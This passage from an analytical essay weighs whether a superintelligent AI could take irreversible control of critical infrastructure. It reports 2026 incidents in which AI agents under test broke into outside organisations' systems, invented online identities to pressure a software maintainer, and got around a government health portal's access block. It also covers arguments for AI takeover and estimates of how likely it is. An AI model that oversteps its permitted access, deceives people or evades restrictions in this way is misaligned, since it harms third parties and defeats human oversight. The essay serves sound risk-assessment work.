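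One reader of her essay suggested that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found communication and concealment useful. This explanation looks simpler, but it is close to the instrumental argument, applied to a goal that lasts days instead of years.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open.

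The three models involved behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be unacceptable, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and did so. The software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
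- A newer, internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That is fair for much of what happened, since the prompts had misled the models, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the mistake. During its run, Mythos 5 also tried and failed to raise money for a phone number so that it could register an account, and eventually found a free way to do so.

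Days later, AISI found its own case in 122 runs of a single hacking challenge by seven models (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

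The AISI runs are the clearest sign yet that an agent may try to enlist people without being told to deceive them. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI cannot be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, referring to the folk-tale spirit who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

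These counts do not establish a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic found six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) across a very large and varied set of records, while AISI found ten in 122 (about one in twelve) on a single hard challenge with internet access. The set-up probably explains at least as much of the difference as the models do.

A case in Australia is closer to ordinary use, because the agent's job was research, not hacking. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending requested information from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked the request, and the agent got around the block to reach files that were not public. The incident happened during training, and the portal held aggregated statistics, not patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access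 to Australian health portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the available evidence shows no wider breach of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without being told. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's review had not noticed anything either, so the known cases are a minimum.

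Google may have had a similar incident. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April.

No agent in the four well-documented cases was a superintelligence, and none gained lasting control of infrastructure. The table compares the cases on the other conditions of the extreme scenario and on what the agents controlled.

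| Case | Conflict with oversight | Restraints that failed | Extent of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, for the sake of a test score | Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Dozens of servers, for about two days |
| Anthropic's review | Partly; the prompts had misled the models | The outside organisations' security; the internet was open by mistake | Parts of three organisations' systems, temporarily |
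| AISI's runs | Yes, including deception of real people | Few; AISI had allowed internet access, and human reviewers held firm | No important system |
| Medicare portal | Yes, the agent worked around a refusal | The portal's access restrictions | Access to files only |

People stopped the attack on Hugging Face and the AISI incident by ordinary means, such as ending the runs and cancelling credentials. Developers discovered the intrusions covered in Anthropic's review and the one at the Medicare portal only afterwards, and one of Anthropic's models had already stopped its attack on its own. In all four cases the agents ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled, and Anthropic states that none of its models copied itself elsewhere. An agent running on stolen computing power, under no developer's control, would be much harder to stop, and these cases don't show how well defenders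 would cope with one.

### Are military agents the likelier threat?

An agent chasing a test score will reach a power grid only if the grid happens to lie in its way. A military agent might have the grid as its target from the start. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that people worried about AI should pay more attention to such weapons, which plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. Their case has four steps:

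1. Governments already threaten infrastructure through cyberspace, because the prospect of losing power, fuel or water puts pressure on a rival. They will want AI agents that can do the same.
2. Fear of falling behind will push them to deploy these agents before testing them properly.
3. A rogue tank or drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software has no such limits. It could copy itself across many networks and repair the gaps as defenders removed it.
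4. None of this needs superintelligence, so the danger will "almost certainly" arrive long before a superintelligent agent does.

Dubber and Lazar acknowledged that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought existing AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack, but were weakest at the final stage, in which the agent decides for itself what to do inside the target.

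They also answer three objections. They reply to the claim that autonomous agents are too fragile by arguing that computer networks are more orderly than the physical world, and that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 though neither could adapt. Others say that copying a large model would create enough traffic to be noticed, but thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies undetected. The third objection is that an international ban could prevent the threat, but inspectors could hardly verify a ban, and stolen code spreads far more easily than nuclear material.

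The weakest step in this argument now looks considerably more plausible, because the Hugging Face agents have since chosen targets, divided up the work and adapted to obstacles for days on a real company's network. They also overwrote one another's work and spent enormous effort on a check that did not exist. Agents this unreliable would still be dangerous as weapons, since one that misread its orders could shut down the wrong country's grid.

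The step from a military agent to one that nobody can stop is less convincing. A government that threatens a blackout to win a concession has to be able to hold back once the other side gives in, so it has a strong reason to keep an off switch. It also has a strong reason not to release something that might spread to its own power stations. Dubber and Lazar's best answer is the "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate by itself if an enemy destroyed the government or cut off its communications, and that its builders might deliberately make hard to stop. They explain why a small country might find this attractive but give no example of one that has built it.

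The technical claim about survival is also uncertain. Dubber and Lazar admit that delays and limited bandwidth would make a model split across distant computers slower to react and easier to detect. They call these engineering problems and expect solutions within a few years, particularly if a wealthy state pays for the work. They may be right, but the incidents of 2026 do not test the claim, since none involved a model spread across stolen machines.

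Every known case of an unauthorised act by an AI in 2026 began in training or testing at a company or public institute, and none began in a military programme. Armed forces still seem the likelier source of an attack on infrastructure, because they have reasons to build agents for that purpose. The absence of known military cases is only weak evidence against this, since armed forces have good reasons to keep such accidents secret. Planners therefore have two possible sources to watch, developers and armed forces.

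Such an attack would still fall well short of the extreme case, because cutting a city's power does not show that an agent can run the grid or keep engineers from restoring power. While the agent follows its government's orders, the attack counts as one directed by humans. If the agent escaped that government's control and copied itself, it would become a case of spreading agents, and defenders might have to restore power several times before removing every copy.

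## What superior intelligence could and could not do

The agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 gained access to servers and files, but not to physical equipment such as pumps or turbines. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at breaking in, but it could not repair a burnt-out transformer through software, and somebody would still have to bring a new one. Researchers disagree sharply about how far intelligence alone would get an agent towards unconstrained control of critical infrastructure.

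### Why intelligence might be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose any conflict with a superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), much of their argument rests on speed. Software can think faster than people and needs no sleep. An agent that thought a hundred times as fast as the engineers opposing it would do more than three months of thinking in a day.

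A superintelligence could also copy itself. A human expert takes about twenty years to raise, but a new copy of an AI is ready almost at once and can work towards the same goal as the others. Yudkowsky and Soares think these advantages would let even an AI with the mind of a "moderately genius human" defeat humanity. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes a similar argument based on numbers, imagining a planet of highly skilled people, as numerous as the world's population and growing fast, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

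At first, the agent would act in the physical world by paying or blackmailing people. Yudkowsky and Soares cite @Truth_Terminal, a language model with an X account that asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations. The agent could then hack critical infrastructure to gain leverage over people, and eventually take over robots and complex machinery. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer automated infrastructure to human labour, so it would need people only for a time.

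Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the agent would win. They compare it to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. A superintelligence might likewise use technology that nobody has invented yet.

Defenders also make mistakes. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computers, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found a port that someone had left open, started the server and finished the task. Defenders have to find every such opening because an attacker needs only one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers grow AI models through training without understanding how the models work inside, so defenders may know little about their opponent.

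The points about speed, copying and human error are convincing for anything an agent can do on a computer. The chess comparison is weaker because both sides in chess start with equal pieces and can see the whole board. A decent player given an extra queen and two rooks would beat Stockfish, and people start with all the mines, power stations and armies. To overcome that advantage, the agent would probably need a lot of human help or the unknown technology.

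Developing new technology requires experiments, which take time. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI could not learn to build microscopic machines from unrelated research, because most of what it would need to know is specific to those machines. The AI could hide the purpose of its experiments but would still have to do them. The essay acknowledges that this may only delay the AI.

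An agent might also control a physical system that it cannot predict well. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a fusion reactor. The hot plasma inside is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but simple, very fast controls hold it in place. Speed can therefore make up for poor prediction if the necessary sensors and actuators, such as the reactor's magnets, are already installed. A power grid has plenty of this equipment, but an open-cast mine has much less.

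In its review of the book, Lawfare considers three questions unsettled, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Safeguards based on mathematics and physics

*Resources for Chapter 6*, from Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics among the questions the book answers. RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater try to base defences on those laws in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They propose treating a superintelligence as an extremely capable but limited attacker. The attacker's limits come from computation (some problems take too many steps to solve), information theory (nobody can work out what the available data do not contain) and the difficulty of manipulating physical things.

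Vermeer and Heitzenrater use the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add safeguards. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also suggest two protections against an AI that works through people, and all six protections depend on assumptions.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What has to be true |
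|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | Stops theft over a network | Nobody carries the keys, or infected equipment, across the gap |
| Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves | Stops signals getting in or out | The door stays shut and nothing inside needs a radio link |
| Post-quantum algorithms | Resist code-breaking by quantum computers | The mathematical problem behind them really is hard, which nobody has proved |
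| One-time pad | Resists code-breaking with any amount of computing power | The key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused |
| Multi-party authorisation | Makes persuading one person insufficient | The people judge independently |
| Shared-secret scheme | Makes stealing one part of a key insufficient | Enough holders keep their parts safe |

Greater intelligence can't solve a problem when the available data don't contain the answer. The one-time pad is a clear example. Suppose Alice sends Bob a four-letter order, shifting each letter along the alphabet by a random amount that only she and Bob know. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible keys, all equally likely. If AIvan tries every key, it will get every possible four-letter message, including both OPEN and SHUT, with nothing to show which is right. Intercepting the coded text therefore leaves the probability of each message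 unchanged: P(message | coded text) = P(message).

This encryption protects only the secrecy of the message. If AIvan guesses that the order is OPEN, it can shift the coded letters so that Bob reads SHUT, without learning the key. Bob therefore also needs an authentication code, which can be built on equally strong mathematics. Even then, AIvan could still cut the cable. A forged or missing order is usually worse for infrastructure than an overheard one.

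Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect an AI to try to get round such protections through people, but they argue that persuasion is uncertain and that each attempt risks discovery. Requiring several people to agree can make the AI much less likely to succeed. Suppose it has a 30% chance of persuading any one key-holder, and the key-holders decide independently. If all five must agree, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If any three of the five can act, which a utility might prefer in case two are ill, the AI's chance rises to about 16%. If a single forged emergency would convince either all of them or none, the chance is still 30% however many key-holders there are.

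Critics of the RAND argument think hardening is worth trying because, if it worked, it would protect infrastructure whoever had built the AI, whereas a well-behaved model from one company does nothing about a criminal who uses another. But human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. The critics also object that engineers would need years to test and retest the defences, which is too slow if AI capability jumps in months. There is also an enormous amount to protect, including weapons, food, water, chemical plants and every software-controlled vehicle, and an AI would only have to defeat enough of it to frighten people into submission.

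The critics are right about scale. A message between Alice and Bob is unusually easy to protect because they can wait until they are sure, whereas a grid has to keep running and depends on thousands of devices that exchange data all day. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to make attacks harder and more likely to be discovered, and to give people time to respond, but they don't promise that the defences will hold. Their aim is realistic for a small number of essential commands, such as the order to disconnect a data centre, even if nobody could protect the whole grid to the same standard.

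### Extinction and control

Michael Vermeer also led a RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The team ignored the question of whether an AI would want to and asked only whether it could. Its starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team examined three routes:

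- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
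- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if the AI could get them made without anyone noticing.

The team concluded that extinction was possible but immensely difficult, and could not happen by accident. To cause it, an AI would need all four abilities listed in the first section. For example, it would have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still be hunting for survivors after society had collapsed.

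*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands surrendered, though it had 9 million inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction. The reply also criticizes RAND for examining only three routes to extinction, arguing that researchers cannot list every idea a superintelligence might have. One reader defended the study, saying RAND had deliberately limited it to extinction.

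That defence is fair, but it means the study has little bearing on the extreme case, which requires control and no deaths. The Rotterdam comparison also leaves out that the German army was already in the country and could bomb another city the next day. An AI would need a threat it could repeat and a way to make people carry out its orders week after week. To gain control, it would therefore still need three of RAND's four abilities: commanding physical systems, dealing with people and keeping the equipment working.

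### An AI in charge of a power grid

Suppose a superintelligence has taken over the control software of a national power grid and locked the operators out. It can balance supply and demand better than they could, but nobody will work for it. The periods below are rough estimates for a large present-day grid and would vary a great deal from country to country.

| What the grid needs | How long the agent might manage without new supplies or human help |
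|---|---|
| Gas | Hours to days after staff stop running the wells and pipelines |
| Repairs to lines and substations | Until the next bad storm in any one district |
| Coal | Weeks to a few months, if machines can move it from the stockpile to the boilers |
| Nuclear power | Up to about two years between refuellings, but staff would shut the reactors down before leaving |
| Large transformers | Years with luck; a replacement often takes more than a year to arrive |
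| Processors for the agent itself | Several years, with less computing power each year |

Without human help, power would probably fail in whole districts within days and across most of the country within weeks. The agent's hardware would last longer. If 5% of its processors failed each year, about 60% would still work after ten years, though the cooling pumps might well fail first.

The agent could last much longer if it didn't care what happened to people. A country needs hundreds of power stations, but one data centre might need only a hydroelectric dam and a short transmission line. The agent could cut off the cities and do without most of the gas, most of the repairs and nearly all of the transformers. But it would lose its leverage over any workers who depended on the grid, and soldiers would know which dam to attack.

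Replacing the processors is the hardest part. In the published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Ajeya Cotra of METR replies that companies may train AI systems on this knowledge, since automating chip production would be profitable, or that the systems may become so good at learning that they can work it out by trial and error.

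Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep running, from miners to power engineers. She would like someone to work out the real number and track it. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps find enough workers by threatening some people and recruiting willing ones.

In practice, though, many people would go on working for the agent. A repair crew that gets a message about a fallen line will go out and fix it, because their neighbours have no power and the message looks like any other. The crew could refuse only if they knew who had sent it. A strike large enough to stop the agent would also cut power to the strikers' own homes and hospitals, and they would have to organise it over networks that the agent might control. So the grid's dependence on human labour gives people power over the agent only if they find out what is happening, can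 agree to stop work and can survive the outage. The agent's best strategy might therefore be to keep supplying electricity and paying workers.

### What robots would change

Robots would reduce the number of people an agent needs, but forecasters disagree widely about when AI systems and robots together will be able to maintain and expand themselves with no human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of fifty years.

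Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today because the AI that controls them isn't good enough, and that kind of problem has been getting solved quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a person can work for decades. He has also seen simpler machines spread slowly. Six years after he saw delivery robots that seemed ready to become common on pavements, the company that made them had grown a great deal, but its robots were still far from ubiquitous.

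Durability matters as much as the number of robots. Cotra mentions a current output of thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If factories made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That is near the bottom of her range for the number of people AI needs now, though a robot need not replace exactly one person. But if each robot broke down for good after a year, only about half would be working. If each lasted a week, as in one of Lee's examples, roughly 100,000 would be in working order, and most of those might be busy repairing the others.

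An article in Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, observed that few if any robots had the agility to fix overhead power lines or buried fibre-optic cables, or to replace failing servers. Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs while people keep the rest, and the remaining work is scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile. He thinks an AI could run a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts that people would put up with it.

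Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing power to run a general AI. A robot without that computing power has to get its instructions over a radio link, so people can stop it by jamming or disconnecting the link.

Humanoid robots may not be the only way for an AI to stop needing people. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence directing people and machines in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological devices that reproduce themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. If it happened quickly, a planner could learn very little from the number of humanoid robots about how long an AI would need people.

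### Fast growth and rival systems

If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few months, defenders would have no time to improve their safeguards by trial and error. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if governments make them beforehand. A sudden jump would make it easier for the agent to break in, because software everywhere would be badly protected. But the jump would not produce any more robots or chip factories, so the agent would still need millions of people to maintain its equipment.

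Over twenty years the position could reverse. Utilities would have time to strengthen their defences, but companies would also have time to build robots and let their repair crews go. Slow growth in capability is safer only if people use the time to preserve their ability to run the infrastructure themselves. The worst combination would be slow growth in which robots replaced the crews, followed by a sudden jump in capability.

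Even without relying on its own machines, the agent might steal money, break into most of the world's important computers and start hiring people within days or weeks. That would be enough to do terrible damage, and perhaps to gain temporary control of a government. To make its control irreversible, the agent would have to keep those people working, or keep them from finding out whom they worked for, until machines could replace them.

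Other AI systems might stop a superintelligence. *Option control* examines the idea that only another superintelligence could prevent a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought recommends spreading data centres, chip supply and access to the best AI among many parties, so that none can dominate. An agent facing equally capable opponents would lose much of the benefit of speed and copying, since they could think as fast and copy themselves too.

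Rival AI systems would help only if they were about as capable as the agent, already had permission to defend the grid and did not join the agent. The attack on Hugging Face is a bad sign that they might join it, because hundreds of agents cooperated in that attack and none alerted a human. But all of those agents came from one company, so the incident shows little about how systems from competing companies would behave. Rival systems could also do harm. Two agents fighting over a grid might wreck it even if neither could keep control of it, and wider access to the best AI would give more people the means to attack.

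A utility that relied on one superintelligence to keep another out would have to give the defender the same fast access to its switches that it feared an attacker would gain. If the defender's goals later turned out to conflict with human oversight, the defender would already have that access.

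## Estimating how likely the extreme case is

The extreme case needs all four conditions to hold at once, so a planner can estimate its probability by assigning a probability to each condition and multiplying them. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but two planners who write them down can see which condition they disagree about, which is hard if they only call the extreme case "plausible" or "remote".

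### Multiplying the four conditions

Each number after the first is a conditional probability, meaning that it takes the earlier conditions for granted. Let S stand for the existence of a superintelligence by 2050, G for goals that conflict with human oversight, R for the failure of every restraint, and C for irreversible control of critical infrastructure. Then:

P(extreme case) = P(S) × P(G | S) × P(R | S, G) × P(C | S, G, R)

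The vertical bar means "given". The last term should be much higher than the chance that today's AI agents permanently take over a power grid, because it applies to a superintelligence that already opposes oversight and has defeated every restraint.

All the inputs in this table are illustrative. They show how the method works and do not come from data.

| Condition, by 2050 | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
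|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence exists | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Its goals conflict with oversight, given the line above | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| No restraint works, given the lines above | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| It controls infrastructure irreversibly, given the lines above | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Product** | **0.0003** | **0.018** | **0.126** |

The central inputs give a probability of 1.8%, or about 1 in 56. The pessimistic inputs give about 1 in 8 and the optimistic ones about 1 in 3,300. The pessimistic result is 420 times the optimistic one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of six. Two people who disagree fairly mildly about each input can therefore reach very different estimates of the danger.

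### Why the conditions move together

If a planner thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, the probability of the extreme case is the average of 0.0003 and 0.126, which is 0.063. If the planner instead averages their answers line by line before multiplying, the averages are 0.35, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.35, and their product is only 0.018.

The second calculation is wrong because it ignores what the planner would learn from each event. If somebody built a superintelligence by 2050, that would be evidence for the pessimist, who gave it a 60% chance, over the optimist, who gave it 10%. The planner should then be about 86% confident in the pessimist (0.6 ÷ 0.7) and raise the chance of conflicting goals from 0.3 to 0.44. If the goals did conflict, the planner should be 97% confident in the pessimist, and the last two inputs would rise to 0.69 and 0.59. Multiplying 0.35 ×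 0.44 × 0.69 × 0.59 gives 0.063 again.

The conditions are probably correlated. A sudden jump in capability would make the first three more likely, while slow progress could make the fourth more likely by giving robots time to replace repair crews.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known published estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He divided the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on those before it:

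1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
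4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the claims, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

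Carlsmith estimated the probability of something different from the extreme case. His systems only have to beat the best humans at some important tasks, so they need not be superintelligent, and many separate systems can do the damage together. But they have to disempower nearly everybody, so a superintelligence that permanently controlled one country's power supply and communications might qualify as the extreme case without meeting his fifth claim. An infrastructure planner can drop his sixth claim, a judgement about the value of the future, with little effect on the estimate, because the first five multiply to 5.4%.

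### Too many steps and too few routes

Almost any event looks impossible if someone divides it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) describes one of his examples, the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 primaries. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his original opinion of Trump, instead of the opinion he would hold if Trump had already won the earlier ones.

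The same thing could easily happen with the fourth condition. A planner might replace the single 0.3 with five steps, in which the agent enters the control systems, stays in them, keeps the engineers out, finds workers and retains them. If the planner cautiously gives each step 0.6, the five multiply to 0.08 and the central estimate falls from 1.8% to about 0.5%. But an agent that has already defeated every restraint would probably be good at staying in a system. The five steps would need to average about 0.79 each to give the original 0.3.

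Carlsmith worried about this and restated his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The agreement is only a weak check, because he was used to the six-step version and deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Overlooking alternative routes also makes an estimate too low. Carlsmith regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound because a similar catastrophe could happen even if one of his claims were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks that listing the steps to disaster biases people towards low numbers. He would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in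 which disaster is extremely unlikely.

The extreme case requires all four conditions by definition, but each condition can come about in more than one way. Suppose there is a 0.15 chance that the agent breaks in and seizes the infrastructure irreversibly, and a 0.2 chance that companies have already handed over enough to make its control irreversible. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 0.32. A planner who considered only hacking would estimate 0.15, less than half the correct figure.

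Counting routes can also make the estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how slight overestimates of the probability of each route can add up to a large one. If ten routes are mutually exclusive and each really has a 2% chance, the total is 20%. Someone who guesses 5% for each gets 50%, though none of the guesses looks unreasonable. Four conditions seem a sensible compromise, provided the planner lists the main routes to each before choosing a number.

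### What researchers and forecasters think

Most published figures come from asking people directly for an overall probability. The largest such survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), took place in 2023. Participants saw one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the version that asked about future AI advances without a deadline. The median of the 1,321 responses was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and a minority of very high ones pulled the mean up.

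Another version of the question was specifically about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is closer to the extreme case, but it doesn't mention superintelligence or infrastructure. People often drop such distinctions when they repeat these results. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), apparently drawing on the same survey, reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, although the 100-year version of the question also included disempowerment.

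The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer was 50.5%. They think this largely reflects who chose to come, along with changes to the question and two more years of AI progress.

AI models' estimates agree with one another far more than people's do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers add very little evidence, since the models learned from much of the same writing and probably absorbed the same published estimates.

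The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced lower figures. Over four months in 2022, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. But *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the experts, that opinions barely converged, and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

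The superforecasters' record on AI is no reason to prefer their lower estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result AI actually achieved, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasters who were wrong about test scores may still be right about extinction.

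Saeri and colleagues ran the most detailed of the recent studies. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, spreading 100 points for each risk across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

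The risk closest to the extreme case was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. Experts estimated about a 17% chance that this would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, whether the harm came from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals, the figures were 21.5% and 12%.

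These figures aren't directly comparable with a 3% chance of extinction this century, because "catastrophic" includes events much less severe than extinction. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a power failure across several countries would qualify. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so an AI that did as much damage as Katrina would count, even if engineers switched it off the next day. The forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison set far stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

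A planner also cannot add up the 24 risks to get the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that figure, and they point out that the outcomes are probably correlated. One accident could count under several headings. They also acknowledge that their panelists were risk specialists with no proven record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried.

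### Four different events

None of these questions describes the extreme case. The table compares the events that people were estimating.

| Event | Published estimate | Deadline | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take power from nearly all of humanity | About 5%, later more than 10% | 2070 | No |
| Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | None | No |
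| Human extinction caused by AI | About 3% | 2100 | No |
| Catastrophic harm from AI with conflicting goals | About 17%, or 9% with precautions | 2030 | Often |

None of the rows requires superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. The extreme case could also occur without killing anyone, so a probability of extinction is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of the extreme case.

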